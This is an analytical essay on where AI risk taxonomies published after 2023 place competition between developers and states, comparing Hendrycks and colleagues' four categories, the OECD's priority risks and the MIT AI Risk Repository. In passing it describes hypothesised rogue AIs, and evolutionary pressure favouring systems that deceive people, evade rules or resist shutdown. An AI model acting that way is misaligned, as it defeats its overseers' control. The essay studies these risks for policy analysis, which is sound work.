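# Where AI risk taxonomies published after 2023 place competition between developers and states

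## What does it mean to place competition in a list of AI risks?

A taxonomy of AI risks sorts the ways artificial intelligence could do harm into named groups. Academics, companies and public bodies have published dozens of taxonomies, nearly all since 2020. The taxonomies differ a good deal in how they treat competition, meaning the pressure on developers or states to build and deploy AI faster, or less carefully, because rivals do. This is commonly called the AI race. The AI Risk Repository, a large database of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls it "competitive dynamics". Some taxonomies give the race its own heading. Others put it under a wider heading, treat it as a cause of the risks they list, or leave it out.

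People want lists of AI risks partly so that they can agree on terms. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents, and they warn that one name often covers several problems. A "privacy" risk, for example, may be a model leaking personal details from its training data or a government surveilling people. The lists also help people remember what to check. Safety engineers go through known sources of trouble before they release a product, and Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* as a checklist for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models). If a risk is missing from the checklist, probably nobody has the job of looking for it. Such gaps are common, since the average document covered 8 of the 24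 kinds of risk that Slattery and colleagues distinguish.

### Hazard, harm and risk factor

Suppose a parcel firm runs a van with a worn brake, and the van fails to stop and breaks a cyclist's leg. The broken leg is the harm. The worn brake is a hazard, a thing or event that can directly cause harm. The risk is the probability of such an injury combined with its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the same legal definition of risk.

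The firm also sets deadlines. Drivers who must finish ninety deliveries by noon put off repairs and brake late, which makes worn brakes more common and crashes more likely. The deadline is a risk factor (sometimes called a "source" or "amplifier"), a condition that makes hazards more likely or more damaging without itself being the harm. The firm set the deadline because a rival had promised its customers delivery by eleven.

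Writers on AI often blur the terms "hazard", "risk" and "threat", a habit that *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes, and the formal definitions also differ. In safety engineering, a hazard is a "potential source of harm", according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses a narrower definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which a hazard is an inherent property, condition or state, such as high voltage, that can cause harm once something activates it. Hazards in this sense are one class of "risk source", which is anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. Gipiškis and colleagues treat "hazard" and "risk source" as essentially the same concept and have no strong preference between the terms.

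Whether competition counts as a hazard depends heavily on the definition. On a generous reading of "potential source of harm", the rival's eleven o'clock promise is already a hazard. But it has little in common with high voltage, and under the ISO wording it is more naturally a risk source of some other kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines hazards as events or activities with the potential to cause harm and gives risk factors a separate glossary entry. Its example of a risk factor is poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for a malicious actor to obtain and misuse an AI system. An AI race, much like poor cybersecurity, makes some later and more direct failure easier.

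### Three ways to sort risks

The most obvious way to sort risks is by the harm that results. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) briefly surveys existing schemes, including one by Renee Shelby and colleagues that has five families of harm. Two of the five are allocative harm, such as a system denying someone a loan or a job, and harm to social systems.

A second way to sort risks is by cause. The same survey describes a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that sorts them by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment.

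A taxonomy can also sort risks by who could prevent them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) showed that the familiar division into misuse and accidents assumes there is one agent whose better behaviour would have made harm much less likely. For misuse (harm that a person brings about on purpose), that agent is a malicious individual whose motives, incentives or access could be changed. For accidents, it is an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations no such agent exists, and that the level of risk would stay about the same if any one party changed its behaviour. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off. They called this view the structural perspective, and Google DeepMind later made structural risk one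 of the four areas in its own scheme.

The van example is classified differently under each principle. If the list sorts by harm, the entry is "road injury", which leaves out the rival firm. If it sorts by cause, the entry could be the brake, the skipped workshop visit, the deadline or the rival's promise, depending on how far back one traces the cause. If it sorts by who could prevent the injury, competition is hard to leave out, because a firm that relaxes its deadlines alone may lose customers to the firm across town, whose vans are no safer. Someone would have to change the terms for both firms at once, for instance with a legal limit on drivers' schedules.

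Published taxonomies seldom sort risks by a single principle. Slattery and colleagues built two taxonomies, one for causes and one for hazards and harms. Gipiškis and colleagues object that the two are not cleanly separated, because the second includes a group for AI safety failures and limitations, which can also be causes. They propose a list of harms alone, but in the accompanying text they still describe competition between companies and countries as a cause of indirect harms.

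### Why competition is hard to file

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Commentators at first blamed the brittle vision systems of such cars. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

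The harm is a road death and the hazard is a self-driving car without its emergency brake. Rivalry is one reason for the engineers' decision, along with worries about their own jobs, and it's hard to say how much each contributed. As in this case, competition harms people mostly through some other hazard, which most lists already include.

The crash also divided people who broadly accept the structural view. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, gives the crash as an example of a risk with structural causes and notes that "accident" would describe it well too. One reader objected to "accident", arguing that the engineers must have realised the change would make the car less safe, and so had decided to put looking good ahead of safety. The post's author largely conceded the point, and added that failures often have a mixture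 of causes, including bad intent, incompetence and incentives. One could classify a case as "structural" when the cause is mostly incentives, but the author found it unclear what "mostly" means. That doubt seems right to me, both for this crash and in general, because a scheme that assigns each risk to one category needs a rule for mixtures, and few schemes have one.

States face the same pressure with less to restrain it, because no authority can bind them all the way a legislature or regulator can bind rivals within a country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons carry serious accident risk. He thought the United States would pursue them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from machine speed.

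Competition shapes how people build AI, and AI also changes how people compete. For example, if AI let one state track and destroy another's nuclear forces, both would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve any AI system. A list of only the harms that AI systems cause directly would omit this case.

### Five placements

An author can make competition a separate category alongside misuse and accidents, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did with AI races in 2023. An author who does this is claiming that the race deserves separate attention and, usually, separate remedies. But the categories then overlap. If a company rushes out a model that helps someone build a weapon, the case belongs under both the race and misuse, and anyone who adds up the categories will count it twice.

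Competition can also be a sub-entry under a heading such as social and economic harm. It is still classified as a risk, but the heading also implies that it resembles the other entries there. Listed beside job losses and energy use, competition looks like a side effect of AI that society has to absorb, whereas under safety failures it would look like a fault in how developers work.

Listing competition as a systemic or structural risk implies that the harm comes from the incentives and interactions of many actors, so no single actor can remove it. However, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* presents structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The label may also affect blame. In a comment under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher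 Rohin Shah remarked that "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organization was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. An author could correctly describe the incentives at Uber and still assign its engineers too little blame.

Some taxonomies have no entry for competition and describe it as a background cause that makes the listed risks more likely or more severe. This treats competition as a risk factor, which fits the causal story of the van best. Competition may still be important in such a taxonomy, since a condition that worsens five risks may matter more than any one of them. But people tend to work through a list entry by entry, so they can easily overlook a cause that appears only in the introduction.

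Finally, a list can leave out competition because it is out of scope, as when the list covers only what a model can do or what a single developer can control. Such an omission implies almost nothing about how dangerous a race is. Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts out of their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which doesn't imply that they no longer consider privacy a risk. Where authors state no scope, a missing entry is harder to interpret, because they may have considered the race and set it aside or may never have thought of it.

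### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The word "systemic" has two main uses in AI policy, and they are close to opposites. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy. In their glossary, these risks come from changes in human behaviour, organisational practices or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

EU law ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces the AI Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Recital 111*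 page states more briefly that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". According to Gipiškis and colleagues, the law presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Under the EU AI Act, a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen may pose a systemic risk, while Bengio and colleagues discuss the same danger under malicious use. They count widespread job losses as a systemic risk, but under the Act someone would first have to tie those losses to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A race between developers fits Bengio and colleagues' meaning of systemic risk fairly well. It fits the Act's meaning badly, because a race is a relation between companies or states, not a capability of a model.

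*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes the legal meaning. It compares that meaning with financial regulation, which has precise technical definitions, and with the EU's Digital Services Act, which lists risk categories but gives no definition. The paper argues that a definition tied to the most advanced models may be out of date before regulators can enforce it.

### A race and a concentrated market

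A race needs at least two rivals close enough to put pressure on each other. Market concentration means there are too few rivals, or only one. Both are failures of competition in some sense, and readers can easily take an entry on one as covering the other.

Competition becomes dangerous when being cautious makes a competitor fall behind, but firms can also compete to have the safest product. Bengio and colleagues define a "race to the bottom" as competition that drives actors to cut safety precautions, quality standards or oversight, step by step, to gain an advantage. Concentration causes harm differently, through the power that the few remaining companies hold over everyone else. Slattery and colleagues accordingly separate competitive dynamics from the centralization of power. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish the two, treating competitive pressure as a cause of risks from AI and monopolistic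 markets as a possible effect of AI, if the technology favours companies that are already big.

Remedies for a race between developers can conflict with remedies for concentrated power. A merger of two leading developers would probably ease the race between them but leave the market more concentrated, while public money for a new entrant could make the market less concentrated but intensify the race. The two problems can also worsen each other. If the first company to build a very capable system stands to take most of the market, companies have more reason to hurry, and the winner ends up with the concentrated power. A taxonomy that lists concentration of power but omits the race covers one possible outcome of the race, but not the unsafe systems that companies might release during it.

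## Which overviews list the AI race as a risk in its own right?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, lists the AI race as one of four categories of catastrophic AI risk, alongside malicious use, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The paper is for a wide audience and includes an invented story and suggested remedies for each category. The MIT repository later used it as one of its sources.

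### Four causes of catastrophe

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale devastation. Organizational risks are accidents caused by the complexity of AI systems and the organizations that build them. Rogue AIs are systems that are more intelligent than people and that people fail to control. The AI race covers competitive pressure that could lead companies and states to deploy AI unsafely, "despite this being in no one's best interest".

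Hendrycks and colleagues sort AI risks by cause into four categories, which they call "risk sources that warrant intervention." They label malicious use an intentional cause, the AI race an environmental or structural one, organizational risks accidental, and rogue AIs internal, citing a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy for these labels. The race is therefore a risk factor with the same rank as the other three causes.

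Hendrycks and colleagues don't defend treating an environmental cause as a category in their introduction, but their chapter on the race contains a reason. It describes the race as a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly from its own point of view and everyone ends up worse off. Suppose military leaders think that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If they see the war as a fight for survival, they may rationally accept the 10 percent risk.

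If the new weapons remove the risk of defeat, the gamble looks worthwhile to anyone who considers defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.10). But the rival can make the same calculation. If both sides take an independent 10 percent risk of losing control, the probability that at least one of them does is 19 percent (1 − 0.9²), and neither gains the advantage it wanted.

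Nobody in this example wants a catastrophe, and the leaders know the odds of one when they deploy weapons they might not control. In a list without the AI race, this outcome would fall under rogue AIs, and the recommended remedy would be better methods of control. Those might help, but they wouldn't change the leaders' reason for deploying the weapons. The leaders would hold back only if they trusted the other side to do the same.

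Hendrycks and colleagues also consider the race more important than anything else on their list. They think an existential catastrophe (extinction or another disaster from which humanity could not recover) would most probably result from a failure to cooperate and end the races. They present this as an opinion and give no probability. It probably influenced how they organized the list somewhat, since few people would make what they consider the most likely cause of extinction a sub-entry.

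### What the 2023 paper puts under the race

The military part of the category covers autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and automated command. AI speeds up combat until human officers can't follow it, so each side hands more decisions to machines, including those about retaliation. A false alarm could then start a war before anyone has time to check it. The paper compares this to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished within minutes. Unlike the stock market, which recovered quickly, a country might not recover from such a war.

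The corporate part begins with companies that put speed before safety. Ford was losing customers to imports when it designed and built the Pinto in 25 months, and the car's fuel tank could explode in a rear collision. Boeing was competing with Airbus when it released the 737 Max, which crashed twice within months and killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues expect similar pressure on AI developers, because a developer that follows rigorous procedures will be slower than one that doesn't.

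They then turn from how AI is developed to how it is used. A company that keeps its human workers may lose to one that automates, so companies automate even if many people would rather they didn't. This could lead to mass unemployment and, later, "enfeeblement", where people depend on AI so completely that they no longer know how to run their own society.

A third part covers evolutionary pressure, where the AI systems themselves compete. Natural selection requires individuals that differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems already meet these conditions to some degree, since developers build many different systems and base the next generation on the most successful ones. Systems that people find hard to switch off, or that evade rules undetected, could therefore become more common without anyone intending it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI systems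 might win the race, rather than a company or a state.

The AI race heading covers a lot, and its entries are of different kinds. Competitive pressure is a risk factor, an autonomous weapon is a hazard, and mass unemployment is a harm. Some of the entries don't need a race. A state without a serious rival might still want autonomous weapons because, as the paper points out, they let a government attack without risking its own soldiers. An employer without competitors would still save money by replacing staff. The paper lists the concentration of power separately, under malicious use, where it discusses people who use censorship and mass surveillance to entrench themselves.

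### How the race worsens the other three

Near the end of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the four causes interact and how the race increases the other three. In one example, a company in a hurry spends less on information security, which is an organizational failure. Someone steals or leaks its model, and it reaches someone with bad intentions. In another, a rushed research team mistakes general improvements in capability for progress on safety. The team then has less time to learn how to control its models, and its faster progress puts more pressure on its rivals. An arms race also makes any loss of control deadlier, because the systems involved have weapons.

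The 2023 paper treats the race both as its own category of risk and as a factor that amplifies the other categories. These treatments are compatible, but they make it hard to draw boundaries between categories, especially between the race and organizational risks. To defend that boundary, Hendrycks and colleagues cite disasters that happened under little competitive pressure, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when the space race had largely died down. They also cite the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979, which followed a procedural failure and poor maintenance and killed at least 66 people.

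Poor maintenance also helped cause the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when toxic gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands. The paper puts Bhopal under the race because the company had cut spending on maintenance and training as its profits fell. The same failure can therefore belong to either category, depending on why it happened. This is consistent for a scheme that sorts by cause, but classifying a new accident requires knowing the motive behind it, and falling profits are rather weak evidence of a race.

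### The race in the Center for AI Safety's textbook

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Hendrycks dated 2025, opens with a revised version of the 2023 paper. The race is still one of four categories, defined in almost the same words and with the same military, corporate and evolutionary parts. The chapter no longer lists remedies for each category, and most of the discussion of remedies comes later in the book.

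Hendrycks loosely matches each risk category to a later chapter, noting that many of the ideas apply to several categories. He pairs malicious use with governance, organizational risks with safety engineering, rogue AIs with the safety of single AI systems, and the AI race with collective action problems. The chapter on collective action problems covers cooperation, the causes of conflict, evolutionary pressure and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

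The race thus kept its rank, but the later chapter has a more uniform subject, the mechanism that makes rivals act against their common interest, whether they are people, companies, states or AI systems. Its headings mention neither autonomous weapons nor unemployment. The chapter is in the part of the book called "Ethics and Society", while safety engineering and rogue AIs are in "Safety". A student who reads only the chapters on safety would learn a good deal about how accidents happen but much less about why a company might knowingly risk one.

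### The OECD's ten priority risks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also lists the AI race as a separate risk. Its report *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024, identifies ten priority risks, and the online summary, *AI's potential futures*, lists "Competitive race dynamics" third. The risk is that companies and countries racing to develop AI may put speed before safety, which can lead to inadequate testing and the deployment of harmful systems. This entry is much narrower than the 2023 category and doesn't cover autonomous weapons, unemployment or evolution. The report's abstract names five of the ten risks as examples, but the race isn't among them.

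The list came from a group of outside experts, co-chaired by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) sets out a plan to identify possible risks, benefits and policies before choosing priorities. By August 2023 the staff had a survey of 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. The items came from the OECD's own research, earlier events and the experts' suggestions, according to its *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024).

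The experts rated, from 0 to 10, how important it was for governments to focus on each item, given its probability and impact. They used the same scale for "actionability", or how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over the next ten to twenty years, assuming the political will existed. Staff took the 20 percent of items with the highest importance, kept those in the top half for actionability, and used them to sketch good and bad futures. In one bad future, international competition drives a race to the bottom on AI safety and ethics and prevents countries from agreeing on shared rules.

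These were early results, and the OECD did not publish the scores in its account of the meeting. Some of the experts also suspected that people had given higher ratings to familiar topics, such as AI safety. The survey's question about like-minded countries may also make international competition look more tractable than it is, because the rival that worries a government most is often outside any such group.

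OECD (2024) reported that by June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and had settled on 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options. The draft report listed the ten most important of each. The ten risks did not have to be of the same kind. They sort roughly as follows in the terms used for the parcel firm, with the closest of the ten recommended policy actions beside each.

| Priority risk | Kind | Closest policy action |
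|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated cyber threats | Hazard | None of its own |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Hazard | None of its own |
| Competitive race dynamics | Risk factor | Mitigate competitive race dynamics |
| Misaligned objectives | Hazard | Invest in AI safety research |
| Excessive power concentration | Harm and risk factor | Prevent excessive power concentration |
| Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Harm | Require risk management |
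| Invasive surveillance | Harm | Restrict or prohibit harmful uses |
| Governments unable to keep up | Risk factor | None of its own |
| Opacity and accountability issues | Risk factor | Promote transparency through disclosure |
| Exacerbation of inequality | Harm | None of its own |

The OECD summary describes opacity as a cross-cutting risk that can make many other risks worse. That description fits the race at least as well, but the summary doesn't apply it there. It lists the race and concentrated power separately, with somewhat conflicting remedies. The OECD wants governments to agree on global safety standards so that competition doesn't lead to unsafe practices, and to ensure fair competition so that power doesn't become concentrated.

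### Does a cause need its own heading to get a policy?

The main argument for a separate category is that a cause without a heading may end up with nobody responsible for it. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this argument when they describe their four causes as the ones that "warrant intervention". The OECD list seems to support the argument, because it has a heading for the race among its risks and a policy action with almost the same name.

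But the rest of the OECD list weakens that support, because it shows that a risk can have a heading but no policy action of its own, or an action but no heading. Cyber threats come first among the risks but have no action of their own. Job losses are not among the ten risk headings, yet one of the ten actions is to prepare workers for them. The survey also asked about solutions separately from risks, so the experts may have favoured action on the race whether or not it was listed as a risk.

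*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for a policy on the race without listing the race as a risk. It starts by claiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) brings several independent catastrophic risks, such as a small group using a well-behaved AGI to take over the world. According to the paper, most of these risks exist even if only a country's adversary is racing, but the country's own behaviour still matters because it affects how likely the adversary is to race. The paper thus treats racing as a choice that a government can assess against a list of risks. If the list included the race, the government would be counting racing as one of the risks of racing.

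The remedies in the 2023 paper are a better reason to give the race its own heading. For organizational risks, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend audits, several layers of defence and better information security, all of which a company can adopt alone. For the race, they recommend safety regulation that holds every developer to a common standard, agreements between countries and, possibly, public control of general-purpose AI. These remedies work only if they also bind rivals. A list that left out the race could easily contain only advice to individual developers, and a developer that followed it might lose ground to one that didn't.

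Even so, some of the remedies under this heading do not address the race itself. The list includes better cyberdefence, which makes attacks less harmful but does not reduce the rivalry, and documentation of training data, which is fairly loosely related to racing. Meanwhile, one proposal for international cooperation, that the United States, the United Kingdom and China build a shared off-switch for AI systems, appears in the section on rogue AIs.

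The objection to listing the AI race as its own risk is that this mixes causes with harms. The resulting double counting makes it hard to know what Hendrycks and colleagues mean when they call the race the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. If a developer hurries to beat a rival and loses control of its system, the disaster presumably counts under both the race and rogue AIs, so the shares of the four causes could add up to well over 100 percent. The overlap is especially large for evolutionary pressure, which favours AI systems that deceive people and resist being switched off, as rogue AIs do.

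The paper's four headings are of one kind, since each names a cause, but the material under them is not. The four causes are probably not on the same level either. The paper's conclusion calls them "proximate causes", meaning the ones closest to the harm, but in its own examples the race is a step or two further back and leads to harm through a leak, a theft or a loss of control.

The OECD cannot make this reply, since its ten risks are openly of different kinds, but it needs one less. It asked experts what governments should focus on, and a government can sensibly focus on both a cause and a harm. Mixing them would cause problems only if someone added up the ten risks or divided a budget between them as though they were independent. For example, money spent on slowing a race might also reduce accidents in critical systems, and an official who counted only its effect on the race would undervalue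 it.

A narrower heading could meet most of the objection. If the category covered only the pressure rivals put on one another, unemployment could go with other economic harms and autonomous weapons with other hazards, while regulation and treaties would still have an obvious place. The textbook's chapter on collective action problems already comes close to this. A separate list of causes, as in the overviews that treat competition as a source of other risks, would also work if the people who assign the work read both lists.

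## How did competition get a subdomain in the MIT AI Risk Repository?

The AI Risk Repository lists the AI race under hazards and harms, not under causes. Its entry, "Competitive dynamics", is one of 24 subdomains in seven domains. It is numbered 6.4 and falls under "Socioeconomic & environmental harms", along with inequality, the falling value of human work and the carbon footprint of data centres. Slattery and colleagues placed it there while merging other people's lists into one. They started from a list of risks from language models that had no entry for the race.

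### How the team collected the risks

On 4 April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language documents that contained a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 documents. Software that learned from the reviewers' decisions ranked the most promising documents first, and the reviewers stopped after screening 7,945, when it no longer found relevant ones. They read 91 documents in full and accepted 43, of which 21 came from the search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts.

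The team included only broad classifications of AI risk and excluded documents about a single category, so a paper entirely about the AI race would not have qualified, however influential it was. They also excluded documents that discussed sources of risk only in very abstract terms. They added both rules after registering their plan for the review, to keep only the most relevant documents. The rules are reasonable for comparing taxonomies, but they mean that the repository shows how often general lists include the race and is a poor guide to how much people have written about it.

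Five team members then copied each category and subcategory of risk into a spreadsheet, with the original name, description and page number. They recorded the risks as the authors had presented them and tried not to interpret. So if an author lists the race as a risk, it enters the database as a risk, even if it is really a risk factor like the parcel firm's deadlines. If an author discusses the race only outside the list, it may not enter at all. The collection includes the 2024 and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report, but Slattery and colleagues coded nothing from either under competitive dynamics.

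### From language-model harms to subdomain 6.4

The team merged the lists using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose an existing classification, sort as much of their material into it as possible, look for themes in the rest, and revise the classification to fit them. They repeat this until the classification works for all the relevant material. This is quicker than building a classification from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the initial choice influences how researchers interpret the material.

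The repository's team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. The paper and its companions were among the most cited in the collection, and the taxonomy covered many kinds of risk and had been revised over several publications. It has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaks of personal data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The last area contains four risks: environmental harm from running language models, greater inequality and worse jobs, damage to creative work, and unequal access to the benefits. All 20 risks in the taxonomy concern what a language model's output, use or operation does to people or the environment, so rivalry between the companies that build the models did not fit.

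Slattery and colleagues describe three rounds of revision in a supplement. In the first, one author tried to code 100 risks and discussed the result with a colleague. They handled the risks that did not fit in two main ways. They created a new area for risks about the safety and failures of AI systems, and they added entries to existing areas for risks that roughly suited an area but none of its entries. The new entries included "Race dynamics and competitive pressure" and "Governance failure", both under environmental and socioeconomic harms.

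The first round thus settled that the race would go in the socioeconomic area. The team's notes on that round give no reason for choosing it over the new area for safety, although the main danger of a race is that someone releases an unsafe AI system. The main text describes some of the leftover material as "competitive dynamics or other failures of governance", which may explain the choice. A social heading would have seemed natural if the team saw the race as something that society had failed to manage.

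The competition subdomain was probably based on very few examples. Competitive dynamics made up about 1 percent of the 777 risks in the first version of the database, so a typical sample of 100 would have contained about one. The main text lists competitive dynamics and other governance failures among the most common leftover risks, but most of these were presumably governance failures, which made up 4 percent of the database.

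In the second round, the same author coded another 100 risks, and the team changed several labels to suit AI in general, not only language models. After this round, the competition subdomain had its present name and number. In the third round, the author coded the remaining 577 risks and presented the result to all the co-authors. They agreed on definitions and separated dangerous capabilities from AI systems that pursue their own goals, which brought the total to 23 subdomains but left the competition subdomain where it was.

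If the team had started from the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which was also in the collection, the AI race would have been a top-level category from the beginning. But that overview has only four categories, and none is an obvious place for a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that leaks a customer's address. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy was a more sensible starting point for a collection with so many everyday harms. The team could still have created a separate domain for competition, as they did for safety, but it would have looked odd with about 1 percent of the risks when each of the seven domains held at least 7 percent.

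### A cause in a list of harms

Subdomain 6.4 covers AI developers and "state-like actors" that develop and deploy AI rapidly for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Nearly all of this definition describes a cause, while most of the neighbouring subdomains are defined by a result, such as lost jobs or energy consumption. The unsafe systems it mentions are a hazard that would normally belong to domain 7, which covers AI safety and failures.

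A longer description in the supplement has the same emphasis. Under strong competition, developers may put profit or influence before the long-term good of society and cut corners on safety. They may also harm everyone else, much as fossil fuel companies do, through pollution, mental illness or misinformation. States in an arms race may take unwise risks, such as letting AI systems carry out cyberattacks or control swarms of drones. Slattery and colleagues draw this description from five documents. Much of it comes from the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, which accounts for four of the eight citations and had already made the race a separate category.

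Subdomain 6.5, governance failure, covers laws and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. It has the same problem as competition, because it is also a condition that lets other harms happen. The two are listed side by side because the team added them in the same round for the same reason.

Slattery and colleagues present the Domain Taxonomy as a list of both hazards and harms, and a race is a hazard on the broadest definition. This supports including competition in the taxonomy, but it is a weaker reason for placing it in domain 6, which has "harms" in its title. The placement also means that an engineer who filters the database for AI safety and failures will not find the entry, while an official interested in jobs and inequality will.

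### Why the list of causes has no place for a race

The repository's other list, the Causal Taxonomy, has no category specific to competition. It classifies each risk by three factors. "Entity" is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. "Intent" is whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each factor also has an "other" option for risks that are ambiguous or fit both answers.

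Suppose a company skips a safety test so that it can launch a chatbot before a rival does, and the chatbot then gives a user dangerous medical advice. The Causal Taxonomy would probably code this case as human, unintentional and post-deployment. The codes would be the same if the company had no rivals and skipped the test because its tester was ill. The taxonomy has no code for incentives, so it cannot separate the two cases.

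Subdomain 6.4 does not fit neatly into the repository's categories for timing and intent. Slattery and colleagues coded 55 percent of its risks as "other" for timing, compared with 25 percent of all risks in the database. This makes sense, because a race begins before anyone deploys a system and continues afterwards. For intent, they coded 40 percent of the risks as intentional and 45 percent as unintentional. Either code is defensible, because a company in a race hurries on purpose but does not expect any accident that results. The categories for entity fit better. Humans are the cause in 65 percent of the risks, and "other" accounts for 25 percent, a share only slightly higher than in the whole database. The subdomain has only about 20 risks, so each one accounts for about 5 percentage points and small differences mean little.

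The Causal Taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, in which an AI system can become dangerous on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment or independently. The environmental category might have suited the AI race, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already used it that way. The MIT team first used "environmental" as a type of intent, for risks without an intentional actor. Their coders found that they used it only to record that there was no actor, so the team moved it to the list of actors. They then reduced that list to AI, human and other, and included the environment under "other".

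The same revisions replaced the word "cause" in the factors with "actor". The coders had found "cause" too broad, since intent and timing also seemed to be part of a risk's cause. An expert reviewer objected that a tool, such as a gun, can be involved in a killing without being an actor, so the team changed the word to "entity". Each of these changes made consistent coding easier. With the resulting taxonomy of causes, coders can record who did something but not what pressure they were under.

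### One category for each risk

Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant category, although they say that their domains overlap and that many risks belong to more than one. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Using a single category avoids the double counting in the 2023 overview, but it also scatters material about the race across the database. A risk that involves both competition and something more concrete often goes under the more concrete heading. At least five other subdomains cover related material.

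| Subdomain | Material related to the race |
|---|---|
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | States use AI weapons for strategic advantage or connect AI to nuclear arsenals |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Organizations hand control to AI systems to stay competitive |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | A few companies or governments monopolize the most valuable AI technologies |
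| 6.5 Governance failure | Developers release badly designed systems because no law gives them a reason to be careful |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | AI agents compete over resources or escalate military tensions |

Autonomous weapons show how much a risk's classification depends on the coder's judgement. The team had a separate entry for them in the safety area after the first round of revision but not after the second, and the final version covers them mainly in subdomain 4.2, under malicious actors and misuse. Slattery and colleagues explain that these weapons can also fail unintentionally, but that the risk usually comes from a human's deliberate decision. However, if a state builds such weapons only because its adversaries do, as Bob Work expected of the United States, the decision is both deliberate and a response to a rival, and a database with one category per risk can record only one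 of these facts.

The rule can also obscure harms that a source discusses under another heading. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues puts mass unemployment and enfeeblement under the race. The repository has subdomains for both (6.2 and 5.2), but the MIT team coded nothing from the overview under either. They did code the overview under competitive dynamics, so they seem to have treated both harms as part of the race. When another author gives unemployment its own heading, the team codes it under 6.2. The same harm can therefore count towards different subdomains, depending on how the source is organised.

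A second tag marking whether a risk involved competition would have solved much of this. The team could still have kept one main category for each risk, so that the totals added up. Without that tag, someone who wants everything in the repository on the AI race has to search the other subdomains by hand.

### How often the race appears

The team published the first version in August 2024 and has added documents three times since. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the size of each release. The last column of the following table counts the documents that Slattery and colleagues mark under subdomain 6.4, on the assumption that they numbered the documents in order of release, which fits the release sizes.

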